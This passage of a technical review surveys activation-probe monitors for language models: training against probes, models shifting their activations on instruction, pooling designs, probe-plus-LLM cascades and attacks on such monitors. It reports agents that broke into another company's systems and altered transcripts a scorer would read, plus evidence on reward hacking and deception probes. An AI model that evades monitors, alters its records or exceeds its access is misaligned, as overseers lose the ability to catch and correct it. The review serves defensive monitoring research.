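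Fel and colleagues produced a code of roughly this kind in a very small network. Every K steps, they found the direction that carried an unwanted feature and removed it from one layer. This is a more drastic intervention than a penalty. When K was 20 or more, the network rebuilt the feature in a linear form, and a linear probe could explain at least 90% of its variation. When K was 10 or less, a linear probe could explain at most 1.4%, but a small neural network could still explain about 99%. The network was still using the feature, since its accuracy right after a new removal was about 80% and it could have reached only 65% without the feature.

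They saw something similar in DINOv2, an image model. They trained it to classify birds while a standard method removed linear information about the background from one layer. A linear probe for the background, refitted at that layer, had an AUROC of 0.59, but a nonlinear probe exceeded 0.98. Linear probes worked again two layers later.

Language models have not clearly shown this effect. In the harmfulness runs where Libon and colleagues fitted new probes from scratch after every update, some later layers became harder to read, but the best layer's AUROC fell by at most 0.04. Fel and colleagues continued one run of training through a probe on Mistral for 400 updates. The original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, meaning it tended to rank harmless answers as more harmful than harmful ones, while refitted linear probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87. Nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher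 than the refitted linear ones, about the same advantage they had in a model trained without a harm penalty.

These results are reassuring for short runs, but not for the much longer training of a commercial model. In the small network, the nonlinear code grew more slowly than the linear one and replaced it only when removal was frequent. A developer who refits probes during a long run should therefore also test nonlinear probes and other layers.

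### Monitors kept out of training

Both sides of the dispute agree that held-out monitors are needed. Critics mainly want interpretability tools kept out of training, while defenders want at least some held back to check the result. A held-out probe is useful only if it still works after the model has been trained against another probe. In Wehner and Fritz's experiment with gradients, held-out probes had an AUROC of about 0.945, compared with 0.957 after ordinary fine-tuning, so the penalty did them little harm.

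The probes had quite different weights, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.25 between pairs, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. But the same text classifier supplied all their labels, so they could share its mistakes and miss the same toxic replies. Semantic evasion could then defeat them all at once. A better held-out monitor would also use different training examples and a different source of labels.

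Reading another layer may not make a held-out probe independent of the training probe either. In Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiments, the penalty acted at layer 19, but the original probes became less accurate from about layer 6 onward, because gradients passed back through the earlier layers. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, where no gradients passed through the training probe, scores did not drift down at layers far from the one that probe read. A held-out probe at another layer therefore gives more protection when training does not pass gradients through the training probe.

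Fel and colleagues propose checking a trained model with a series of progressively different monitors: the original probe, a refitted linear probe, a nonlinear probe, a probe at another layer, and finally a separate model that reads the text. If only the separate model detects the behaviour, a developer can still catch it but has lost the advantage of reading activations. If a held-out probe has only drifted, realigning it without labels or setting a new threshold may repair it.

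Developers can also make a held-out monitor less reliable without putting its score in the reward. If they keep changing the training settings until the monitor no longer flags the model, they are selecting for models that it doesn't flag. Suppose that half of all training runs produce a deceptive model, and that the monitor catches 80% of those and never flags an honest one. Of every 100 runs, 50 produce honest models and 10 produce deceptive models that pass. A developer who keeps training new models until one passes has a 10 in 60 chance, about 17%, of releasing a deceptive model. That is far lower than the 50% chance without a monitor, but higher than the 10% chance that any single run produces a deceptive model the monitor misses. The risk is higher still if the developer uses each alarm to design the next run, because the changes may then favour deception that the monitor misses. Developers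 can avoid this problem by keeping a second monitor for a single final check and not using its result to adjust the training.

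## Whether models can change their own activations deliberately

In the experiments so far, training changed the activations. A trained model might also change its activations during a conversation, with its weights fixed, in response to something in the text. Keeping a monitor's scores out of training would not prevent that. "Deliberately" here means only that the activations change as instructed, whether or not models have intentions.

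### Copying one thing while thinking of another

Most of this research follows an experiment in Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey asked a model to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a second version, Lindsey told the model not to think about the word. The copied sentence is the same either way, so a reader can't tell from the output which instruction the model received.

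To look for the difference in the activations, researchers need a direction that stands for aquariums. They give the model the request "Tell me about aquariums", record the activation h at its last token, and subtract the average activation for the same request about other words:

c = h(aquariums) − average of h(w) over other words w

Lindsey then measured the cosine similarity between c and the activations at each token of the copied sentence. In every Claude model tested, the similarity was higher when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. Even when told not to, most models represented the word slightly more strongly than normal, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

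Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. Sentences that only mentioned the word, such as "I often think about aquariums", had a much weaker effect or none, so the word's presence in the prompt does not explain the result. In the older Claude 3 models, the concept was still detectable in the last layer, just before the model outputs its next token, but in Claude Opus 4.1 it had faded by that layer.

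Lindsey points out that none of this requires a model to observe its own activations. An instruction to think about a word may lead the model to mark that word as important for attention, the mechanism through which layers use earlier tokens, so that later tokens draw on it more heavily. People often ask models to talk about a given topic, so models probably learned to mark words this way for those requests and do the same when told to "think" about a word.

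An independent replication on 14 open models from three families, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, supports this simpler explanation. In every model, the concept was above its normal level after the "think" instruction, and the gap between the two instructions showed no clear trend with model size. An ability present in a model with 0.3 billion parameters is unlikely to depend on sophisticated self-knowledge.

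### A benchmark of activation control

The size of the gap alone does not show how precisely a model controls its activations. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this precision and tests 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. The benchmark uses 50 neutral sentences and ten everyday concepts, such as bread and deserts, and keeps only trials in which the model copied the sentence almost perfectly. It measures the length of the activation's projection onto the concept's direction, which, unlike cosine similarity, also rises and falls with the overall size of the activation.

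Five of the six measures express an effect in standard deviations, written d′. For the first measure,

d′ = (average signal with the instruction − average signal without it) / standard deviation without it.

If the signal for bread has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 across the sentences with no instruction, and a mean of 24 after "think about bread", then d′ is (24 − 10) / 2 = 7. The remaining measure is the rank correlation between the signal and the strength (1, 2, 3 or 4) at which the model is told to think about the concept. The table shows the results for the models with the highest and lowest overall scores.

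| What the measure tests | Value that counts as full control | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the concept's signal | 16.4 | 13.96 | 0.74 |
| Pushing it below its normal level | 3.0 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Putting four strengths in order | 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Placing it in the requested part of the sentence | 6.90 | 4.82 | −0.22 |
| Raising it on every type of word | 4.11 | 3.42 | −0.20 |
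| Confining it to a requested layer | 5.0 | 0.027 | −0.007 |
| Overall score, S | 1 | 0.538 | 0.059 |

To combine the measures, Kowalski and colleagues divide each result s by its full-control value D and convert it to

p = ½ + ½ · s/D,

so that no control gives 0.5 and full control gives 1. They multiply the six values of p together and take the sixth root, which gives the geometric mean G. The overall score is S = 2G − 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, the values of p are about 0.93, 0.57, 1.00, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.50. Their geometric mean is 0.769, so S is 0.538.

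That score is higher than it looks. No model could confine a concept to one layer, and few could push it far below its normal level. A model with no control on those two measures and full control on the other four would score only 0.59. However, three of the measures define full control as 2% more than the best of these 25 models achieved, so the score mostly compares the models with one another. The six measures also overlap, and Kowalski and colleagues estimate that they contain about four independent pieces of information.

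Scores did not rise with size or general ability. GLM 5.2, the largest model, came 19th with 0.271, behind several models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Newer models often scored lower than older ones from the same family. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 0.389, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.351, and the two Gemma 4 models scored 0.249 and 0.175. Lindsey had seen a similar pattern in Claude, where earlier, less capable models tended to show a larger gap between "think" and "don't think". Kowalski and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may have weakened this kind of control, or that newer models control their activations in subtler ways that a single direction doesn't capture.

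When asked to represent a concept at numbered strengths, most models represented it more strongly for higher numbers, which could matter for a monitor with a fixed threshold. They controlled timing less precisely. Models could raise a concept in roughly the requested third of a sentence, most reliably the last third, but when asked to switch at an exact point, they started and stopped in the wrong places. They had almost no control over which layers carried the signal. It appeared across the deeper half of the network whichever layer the instruction named, which gives monitor designers some reason to read more than one layer.

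Copying a sentence is easy, so Kowalski and colleagues also had Gemma 3 27B factorise polynomials while thinking about a concept. Its accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest problems to 11% on the hardest. The concept's signal remained above normal at every level except perhaps the hardest, where the estimate was too uncertain to tell. The instruction to think about the concept did not reduce accuracy. The experiment tested only one model and doesn't rule out a modest weakening of control on harder tasks.

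No developer is known to have trained any of these models to control their activations. Kowalski and colleagues tested saved versions of two Olmo models from throughout training to see how the ability develops. Scores were between about 0.09 and 0.23 early in pretraining, when a model only learns to predict text. They reached about 0.38 by the end of pretraining and 0.40 to 0.42 after the training that turns the model into an assistant. Part of the rise may reflect better understanding of instructions, since a model that cannot follow the request will score poorly even if it can control its activations.

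### Control, or a record of the instruction?

Kowalski and colleagues also tested four kinds of monitor, including linear probes and the tool that translates activations into sentences. All four read some of the instructed states much worse than others. The monitors were standard versions, not strengthened against such changes. The prompt also stated the instruction openly, so anyone reading the conversation would have seen it.

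A missed detection is also harder to interpret here than in a test of deception. A model can copy a sentence about a bus without representing bread, and if the concept is absent from its activations, a monitor that detects nothing is correct. But a model that tells a lie may have to represent the truth to avoid saying it, which could make that representation harder to remove.

One critic of the benchmark objected that models may only be keeping a record of the task. A model told to think about bread at strength 3 might represent something like "side topic: bread; requested strength: 3", and this record would affect its activations as it writes. A model told to avoid bread would also need to represent what to avoid, perhaps along a different direction from the ordinary concept. A monitor for the ordinary concept would then miss information that was still present in another form.

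The researchers accepted that this was possible but thought it was part of what they had set out to measure. In their view, a model that holds an instruction and changes its activations accordingly has a form of control. They compared it to written reasoning, where a model that rephrases its reasoning on request counts as able to control it. The critic still thought "control" was too strong a word for different prompts producing different internal states.

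Whether a model can continue the monitored behaviour while its score falls matters more to a monitor's operator than the choice of word. The independent replication tested this on two Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The models deliberately gave wrong answers to some questions, and in some runs the prompt also told them to evade a deception probe. When told to do so, they still gave wrong answers, and the probe's performance did not change beyond the margin of error. Both models had clearly controlled their activations in the copying task, but that control did not carry over to a behaviour they had to sustain.

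### Learning from a monitor's score

A model might do better if it could see the effect of its attempts. In neurofeedback, a device shows people their own brain activity, and they can learn to regulate it, even down to the firing of a single neuron. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to language models and reported that models could control their activations. But their prompts included example sentences with scores, so a model could have worked out which kinds of sentence scored well and written more of them. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed that shortcut and found no reliable control.

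Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, compared the two explanations. After each sentence, they showed the model a score calculated from its activations and asked it to raise or lower the next one. They scaled the scores so that 98% of ordinary sentences fell within a range of 100 points. When Gemma 4 31B could write its own sentences, it moved its score 24 points in the requested direction. But it moved other models' scores by similar amounts when it wrote sentences for them, even though it had no access to their activations. Its success therefore came at least partly from its choice of words.

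Baldelli and colleagues then fixed the sentence, so that only the way the model processed it could change. Seven of ten models showed no control. For the other three, the scores under "raise" and "lower" ended 0.4 to 1.8 points apart. Two of these three, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, had scored near the bottom of Kowalski and colleagues' benchmark. Qwen 3.5 9B and Olmo 3.1 32B had scored well on that benchmark but showed no control in this test. Following an instruction to think about something and learning from a numerical score therefore seem to be different abilities, and a developer who tested only one could miss the other.

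The same researchers repeated the test with monitors for deception and five other properties, using sentences that the monitors already scored fairly high. Averaged over the six monitors, none of the eight models, which had 9 to 32 billion parameters, lowered the score as instructed, and one raised it by about a point. Letting the models reason in writing first did not produce any lasting control. The length of the conversation affected the scores much more than any deliberate control did. Scores for an unchanged sentence drifted by tens of points as the conversation grew longer, whether the feedback was real or random.

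All these results come from models that were not specifically trained to control their activations, so they set a lower limit on what is possible. *Neural Chameleons*, a 2025 study, found that a model trained to conceal harmless concepts can also evade safety monitors it was not trained against.

### From ability to inclination

In each of these experiments, the model received instructions in its prompt, so none shows a model changing its activations on its own initiative to avoid oversight. A model could be able to change its activations without being inclined to avoid a monitor, or vice versa.

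The most recent evidence on frontier models mainly concerns what they write and do. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 2 December, describes monitors that read an agent's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

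凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was problems that would take such a student about six minutes. As models do more of their work without writing it down, monitors that read activations become more valuable, and so does knowing whether models can control what those monitors read.

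Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Here too, the models were following explicit instructions, and the institute gave no figures for how often they do this in ordinary use. Two findings about GPT-6 Astra also describe ability. OpenAI acknowledges "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's written reasoning, as quoted in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the model controls that reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6, did.

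There is some evidence that models are inclined to interfere with monitoring, but it concerns text and records rather than activations. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once told that a monitor was watching. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, which they believed a scorer would read. According to Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post that quotes METR's report, about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small successful alterations. Henry also notes that the report never mentions activations. The incident suggests that agents may interfere with a record they expect someone to check, but it doesn't show whether they would or could do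 the same with their activations.

Researchers could test this directly by telling a model that a monitor reads its activations, without instructing it to do anything about it, and checking whether the monitor's recall falls while the bad behaviour continues. Any added text changes the activations, so they would need to compare this notice with notices of similar length about something irrelevant. They would also need to use the same stored replies in both conditions, as in any measurement of drift.

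A reassuring test result would be hard to generalize to ordinary use if the model suspected it was being tested, because it might avoid the monitor only when it didn't suspect a test. In 96% of runs in one of the UK institute's pre-release evaluations, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

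## Which monitor designs hold up against attacks they were not built for

Companies that run activation monitors on public chatbots mostly worry about hostile users who word harmful requests so that a monitor will miss them. To test a design against these users, researchers keep the model's weights fixed and vary the text it receives. These tests measure how well a monitor works on unfamiliar input, but not whether it would still work after training that pushes the model to evade it.

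### From token scores to one verdict

A probe can score every token of a text, but the monitor needs a single score to compare with its threshold. Designers call the step in between pooling. If the token scores are s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, the simplest choices are

mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

maximum = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ

last token = sₙ

A probe that scores only the last token can work because the model's layers carry information forward from earlier tokens. If the probe scores every token, a developer can colour the text by score to see where the scores are high. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a mean-pooled probe.

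An attention probe learns which tokens deserve the most weight. It has two lists of weights, q and v, and combines the activations y₁, …, yₙ (which often pass through a small neural network first) as

(e^(q·y₁) × v·y₁ + … + e^(q·yₙ) × v·yₙ) / (e^(q·y₁) + … + e^(q·yₙ))

Here v·y is a token's score and e^(q·y) is its weight.

Two other methods look for a stretch of high scores. One updates a moving average after each token, using m_j = α·s_j + (1 − α)·m_(j−1), where α is between 0 and 1. The other averages the scores in a rolling window of, say, ten consecutive tokens. In both methods, the monitor uses the highest average.

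Suppose that ordinary tokens score −1, each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores 3, and the monitor flags any text that scores above 0. The attention probe gives each harmful token e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of any other token. The table compares three prompts: a 100-token prompt that contains the request, a 100,000-token prompt that contains the same request, and a harmless 100,000-token prompt in which one stray token scores 4.

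| Pooling method | Short harmful prompt | Long harmful prompt | Long harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 2.97 | −0.72 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Ten-token window | 3.00 | 3.00 | −0.50 |

Only the window classifies all three prompts correctly. In the long harmful prompt, ordinary tokens outnumber harmful ones by about 2,000 to one, so even the attention probe's weights can't compensate. The maximum catches the request but also flags the harmless prompt because of one token. The window can also flag a harmless prompt if three stray tokens with a score of 4 fall close together.

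A monitor that uses the highest token score is more likely to raise a false alarm on a longer text, just as repeated checks of one task make a false alarm more likely. If each token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens will trigger at least one about 0.1% of the time, and a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time.

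A window may have no advantage on short texts. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared pooling methods on texts of at most 512 tokens. Across 20 subjects, scoring the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. Averaging over the model's reply alone gave 0.932, so much of the mean's disadvantage came from including the prompt.

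Pooling can't correct the token scores of a probe that depends on individual words. In one example from *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), most of the probes flagged a harmless discussion of game strategy. Pooling over a window would give the same false alarm if the keywords were close together.

### What the Gemini tests found

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built monitors to catch requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The monitors read only the user's input. These requests are hard to identify because defenders and students ask many of the same questions as attackers.

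The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and on conversations with several turns, and set thresholds on other short prompts. They then tested the probes on three kinds of attack that this training did not include. The first placed harmful requests inside very long prompts filled with code. The second applied publicly known jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) to short requests. For the third, Gemini 2.5 Pro reworded each request, and an automatic check confirmed that the resulting reply was still harmful. The researchers measured false alarms on harmless long prompts, which averaged over 900,000 tokens. For each probe design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on the validation data.

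| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Reworded attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 14.15% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 35.50% |
| Attention probe, switched to the maximum after training | 0.0% | 43.97% | 3.94% |
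| Attention within ten-token windows (selected probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge the text | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% |

The long-prompt results follow the pattern in the worked example. Probes that used the mean or ordinary attention missed nearly all the attacks, while the probe that used the maximum caught every attack but flagged almost half of the harmless prompts. The selected probe computes a separate attention average in each window and keeps the highest. It missed 3.03% of long attacks at a false positive rate of 1.23%, although it had never trained on a long prompt. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, mostly because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory.

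On reworded attacks, however, the selected probe did little better than the mean. The tokens of the harmful request seem to have received low scores, which a better pooling method cannot change. These prompts were short, so ordinary tokens did not dilute the request's scores. The moving average and the maximum missed the fewest of these attacks, probably in large part because they flagged so much. Both also flagged 70% or more of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

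Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many reworded attacks as the selected probe, but it also raised more false alarms on harmless security questions (14.1%, compared with 6.7%), so part of its lead may come from flagging anything about security more readily. On the publicly known jailbreaks, the selected probe missed only 2.4%, while Flash missed 8.7%. The probe may have done much better on these jailbreaks than on reworded attacks because many of them leave the original request in the text, whereas rewording replaces it. A monitor's recall on one kind of unseen attack is thus a poor predictor of its recall on another, as it was for masks and photographs in face recognition.

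The final version of the reworded test, which Kramár and colleagues call adaptive, reworded each request only once and did not use the monitor's verdict to improve the next attempt. A more elaborate version told the attacking model whether it had succeeded, but was not significantly better. They say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of truly adaptive attacks.

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by automated trial and selection, to search for new probe designs. The best probe it found missed 4.76% of long attacks and 27.61% of reworded ones. Its overall performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of the selected probe, and both clearly outperformed the older designs.

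### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A language model that reads text is slower and far more expensive than a probe, but it makes different mistakes. In a cascade, the probe judges every text and sends only some of them to the language model. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- if the probe's score is at most τ₁, the text passes;
- if the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, the language model decides;
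- if the score is at least τ₂, the monitor flags the text.

The average cost per text is c_p + d·c_L, where c_p is the cost of running the probe, c_L is the cost of running the language model, and d is the share of texts that fall between the thresholds and so go to the language model. The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model, so sending 8% of texts to the language model costs about 8% as much as having it read everything.

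Kramár and colleagues used a weighted measure of error in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most. On this measure, a cascade in which a probe refers some cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when the probe referred about 8% of cases. Referring more raised the error because Flash's verdict then replaced the probe's on cases where the probe was more reliable. Flash also worked better as the second stage than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is larger and more expensive. The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the evidence is stronger for the large saving than for the gain in accuracy.

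A cascade helps only if the probe is uncertain about the attacks it would otherwise miss. If a is the share of attacks that score at least τ₂, b the share between the thresholds and L the language model's recall on those, then

recall of the cascade = a + b·L

Suppose the probe flags 25% of a new kind of attack outright (a) and sends another 35% to the language model (b), which catches 80% of those it receives (L). The cascade then catches 53% of the attacks. Even a perfect language model would raise this only to 60%, because the other 40% score below τ₁ and never reach it. A developer could lower τ₁, but the language model would then have to check more harmless texts, which takes more compute. Checking a random sample of the texts that pass would show whether the probe is giving low scores to some attacks.

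### Adding a probe's score to a text classifier's

Anthropic uses probes in a similar way, but the second stage cannot completely overrule them. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes on a model performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of that model's size, with almost no extra computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then built a complete system for detecting requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

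Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe that reads activations from every layer and judges a reply as the model writes it. Each training label covers a whole exchange, so ordinary training penalises the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a conversation that later turns harmful. They therefore smoothed the scores over 16 tokens and weighted the training error at token t in proportion to e^(z_t/τ), where z_t is the smoothed score and τ here sets how strongly the highest scores dominate. With τ = 1, three tokens that score 2, 0 and −3 receive about 88%, 12% and less than 1% of the weight. A low score on a harmless opening then adds little to the training error, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation adds a lot. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most.

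When the probe's score is high enough, a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the result is 0.75. A strong signal in the activations can therefore keep the result positive even when the classifier scores the text as harmless.

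On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers, the probe and this classifier together did better than either did alone, and better than a pair of text classifiers that took more compute to run. The probe and the text classifier ranked the exchanges less similarly than the two text classifiers did, which suggests that reading activations adds information. The results somewhat overstate how well the combinations perform, because the researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data, though equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and classifier. Biometric researchers found the same benefit when they combined algorithms that made different mistakes.

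In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of all exchanges to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single text classifier that reads every exchange.

Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. This is a harder test than replaying stored prompts because attackers can keep changing their approach. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. That is a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation of classifiers. But one discovery is too few for a firm comparison. If attempts were independent, one discovery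 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, above the older system's measured rate.

### Newer systems

Cyberattacks by people using AI agents increased in autumn 2026, and developers have begun to monitor what an agent does over long tasks as well as what a user asks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a recurrent probe trained on Beam, a model from the AI developer Reflection AI, where the work was done. A recurrent probe keeps a running summary, here 128 numbers, and updates it after every token, so it can judge a command in light of an earlier request without rereading the conversation.

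Language models split the training conversations into more than a million passages and labelled each one. Probes trained on these labels were much better at locating harmful passages than otherwise identical probes trained on one label per conversation, but slightly worse at recognising harmful conversations.

The researchers set thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in separate validation data. On test conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large open model that read the text, caught 72.7%. But the probe also flagged a larger share of harmless passages (10.8%, compared with 7.2%), and the two caught almost the same share of harmful conversations (94.1% and 92.6%). The probe's main advantage was that it located the harm better, which matters if the operator wants to interrupt an agent before it acts. A simpler probe that scored each token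 separately caught 83.3% of harmful passages.

Outside these long tasks, text monitors kept an advantage. On single requests about cybersecurity, the recurrent probe had the highest AUROC, at 0.962, but all three language models did better at false positive rates below 10%. They also flagged at most 0.09% of harmless coding sessions, compared with 0.56% for the probe, although they judged whole sessions while the probe checked every token. An operator who needs very few false alarms might therefore still want a text monitor to confirm the probe's flags.

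Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated attacker had used successfully against Beam. The share of all attempts that succeeded and escaped a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. At least one successful attack still went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. The attacker had never received the probe's verdicts, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would resist an attacker who could adapt to it.

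The probe also did worse on real traffic than on simulated conversations. At a stricter setting, meant to flag 1% of harmless conversations, it detected 92.1% of harmful conversations from the researchers' own simulations but 72.7% of those from deployment. Recall on generated data therefore probably overstates recall in deployment, just as fingerprint detectors did better on familiar scanners.

Other developers use probes to watch for misbehaviour by models themselves. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal traffic. Activation probes form the first layer. A model then reviews the flagged cases, followed by an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, before people respond. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking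 and that probes detect it in real time. Such monitors are more exposed to training pressure than monitors of users' requests, because developers have a direct reason to train away the behaviour the monitors flag.

### Why resistance to users is not resistance to training

A hostile user can change only the text, but training the model can also change the activations that a given text produces. A monitor design could therefore handle every unfamiliar text well and still fail after the model is trained.

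In the worked example, windows help because they stop ordinary tokens from diluting a harmful passage, whose tokens still score 3. If training lowered those tokens' scores to −1, every pooling method in the table would give the long harmful prompt a score of −1. Windows might protect somewhat against semantic evasion, since a penalty based on the mean could reward a model for surrounding bad passages with harmless text. But the reward-hacking probe in Wong and colleagues' study used attention, and its scores still drifted.

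Direct attacks on monitors give reason for caution, as does *Neural Chameleons*. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) report that some probes failed almost completely and that anomaly detection was also vulnerable. They also found that certain probe designs held up better and that evasion reduced the model's performance on a complex coding task. That loss is encouraging for defenders, but it may not deter evasion on easier tasks.

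More varied training data also helps mainly against the kinds of attack it includes. Adding long prompts cut an attention probe's misses on long attacks from 88% to 1%, but misses on reworded attacks, which the added data did not cover, fell only from 43% to 36%. In Wong and colleagues' runs with new seeds, even including examples of the exact loophole did not prevent drift under training pressure.

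Combining a probe with a text monitor should help against representation evasion, because the text monitor, like a frozen copy of the model, does not depend on the trained model's activations. The combination offers less protection against semantic evasion, which also defeated the text judges in Wong and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments used judges and probes separately, so they don't show how well a combined score would perform.

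Anomaly detection, the one-class approach from biometrics, might need a new baseline of harmless activations after every model update. Training against the detector could also favour bad behaviour whose activations stay within the normal range.

The table sets these four defences against three tests. "Empty" marks a combination that none of these studies tested.

| Defence | Known attacks | Unseen attacks | Training pressure |
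|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling over short windows | Missed 8.6% of ordinary short attacks, compared with 13.7% for a mean linear probe (Kramár and colleagues) | Long attacks missed fell from 99% to 3%, but reworded ones only from 48% to 42% (Kramár and colleagues) | Empty |
| More varied training data | Detection kept improving up to about a million labelled passages (Alfano and colleagues) | Adding long prompts cut misses on reworded attacks from 43% to 36% (Kramár and colleagues) | Empty for variety; examples of the exact loophole suppressed hacking but did not prevent drift (Wong and colleagues) |
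| Fusion with a text monitor | Better than either monitor alone on recorded jailbreaks (Cunningham and colleagues) | One serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts by human testers (Cunningham and colleagues) | Empty |
| Anomaly detection on activations | Empty | Vulnerable to attacks aimed at the monitor (Bailey and colleagues) | Empty |

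## What theory says about whether a reliable monitor must exist

Experiments can only test the monitors and training methods that researchers have thought of, but one argument in the defender's favour applies to any method. If a model's later behaviour depends on a piece of information, the model must carry that information until it acts on it, so some decoder should be able to recover it from the activations.

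Information theory makes this precise. The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Suppose that a condition Z affects the activations H, that H affects the behaviour B, and that Z has no other route to B. Then the data-processing inequality, which *Information theory and adaptation* (2010) gives in this form, holds:

I(Z; B) ≤ min( I(Z; H), I(H; B) )

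Suppose half of all prompts contain some cue, and the model cheats in 90% of cases with the cue and 10% of cases without it. If Z is whether the cue is present and B is whether the model cheats, I(Z; B) is about 0.53 bits. Because the model's remaining layers compute B from the activations H, H must carry at least 0.53 bits about the cue. Those layers are also a decoder for the cue, since B matches it 90% of the time.

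H has to include every route by which the condition affects the behaviour. For the next token, the activations of all tokens at one layer are enough, but a probe on the last token reads only some of them. In a longer reply, the condition can also affect later tokens through what other layers computed for earlier ones.

The guarantee is weakest where a monitor would be most useful. A decoder made of the remaining layers predicts what the model is about to write, which the operator can read anyway. Suppose Z is whether a false statement is a lie or a mistake, and the model would write the same sentence either way. Then I(Z; B) is zero, and the inequality guarantees nothing. It guarantees something only if the difference eventually affects what the model does, for example if a lying model later acts on the truth.

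Mutual information also doesn't measure how hard the information is to decode. The same inequality applies to the step from text to activations, which is why Gao's ideal observer could do without activations. *Conditional probing* (2021) concludes that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. Researchers instead measure how much a chosen family of decoders, such as linear probes, can reduce the average prediction error compared with the best constant guess. The result depends on the family, and finding the best decoder in it requires labelled examples, which may not exist for the deception that matters.

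A probe that can decode information from a model's activations may not reveal how the model uses that information. An honest model and a lying one can both represent the true answer, the honest one to state it and the lying one to avoid stating it. A probe that recovers the answer would work equally well on both.

### When linear probes fail

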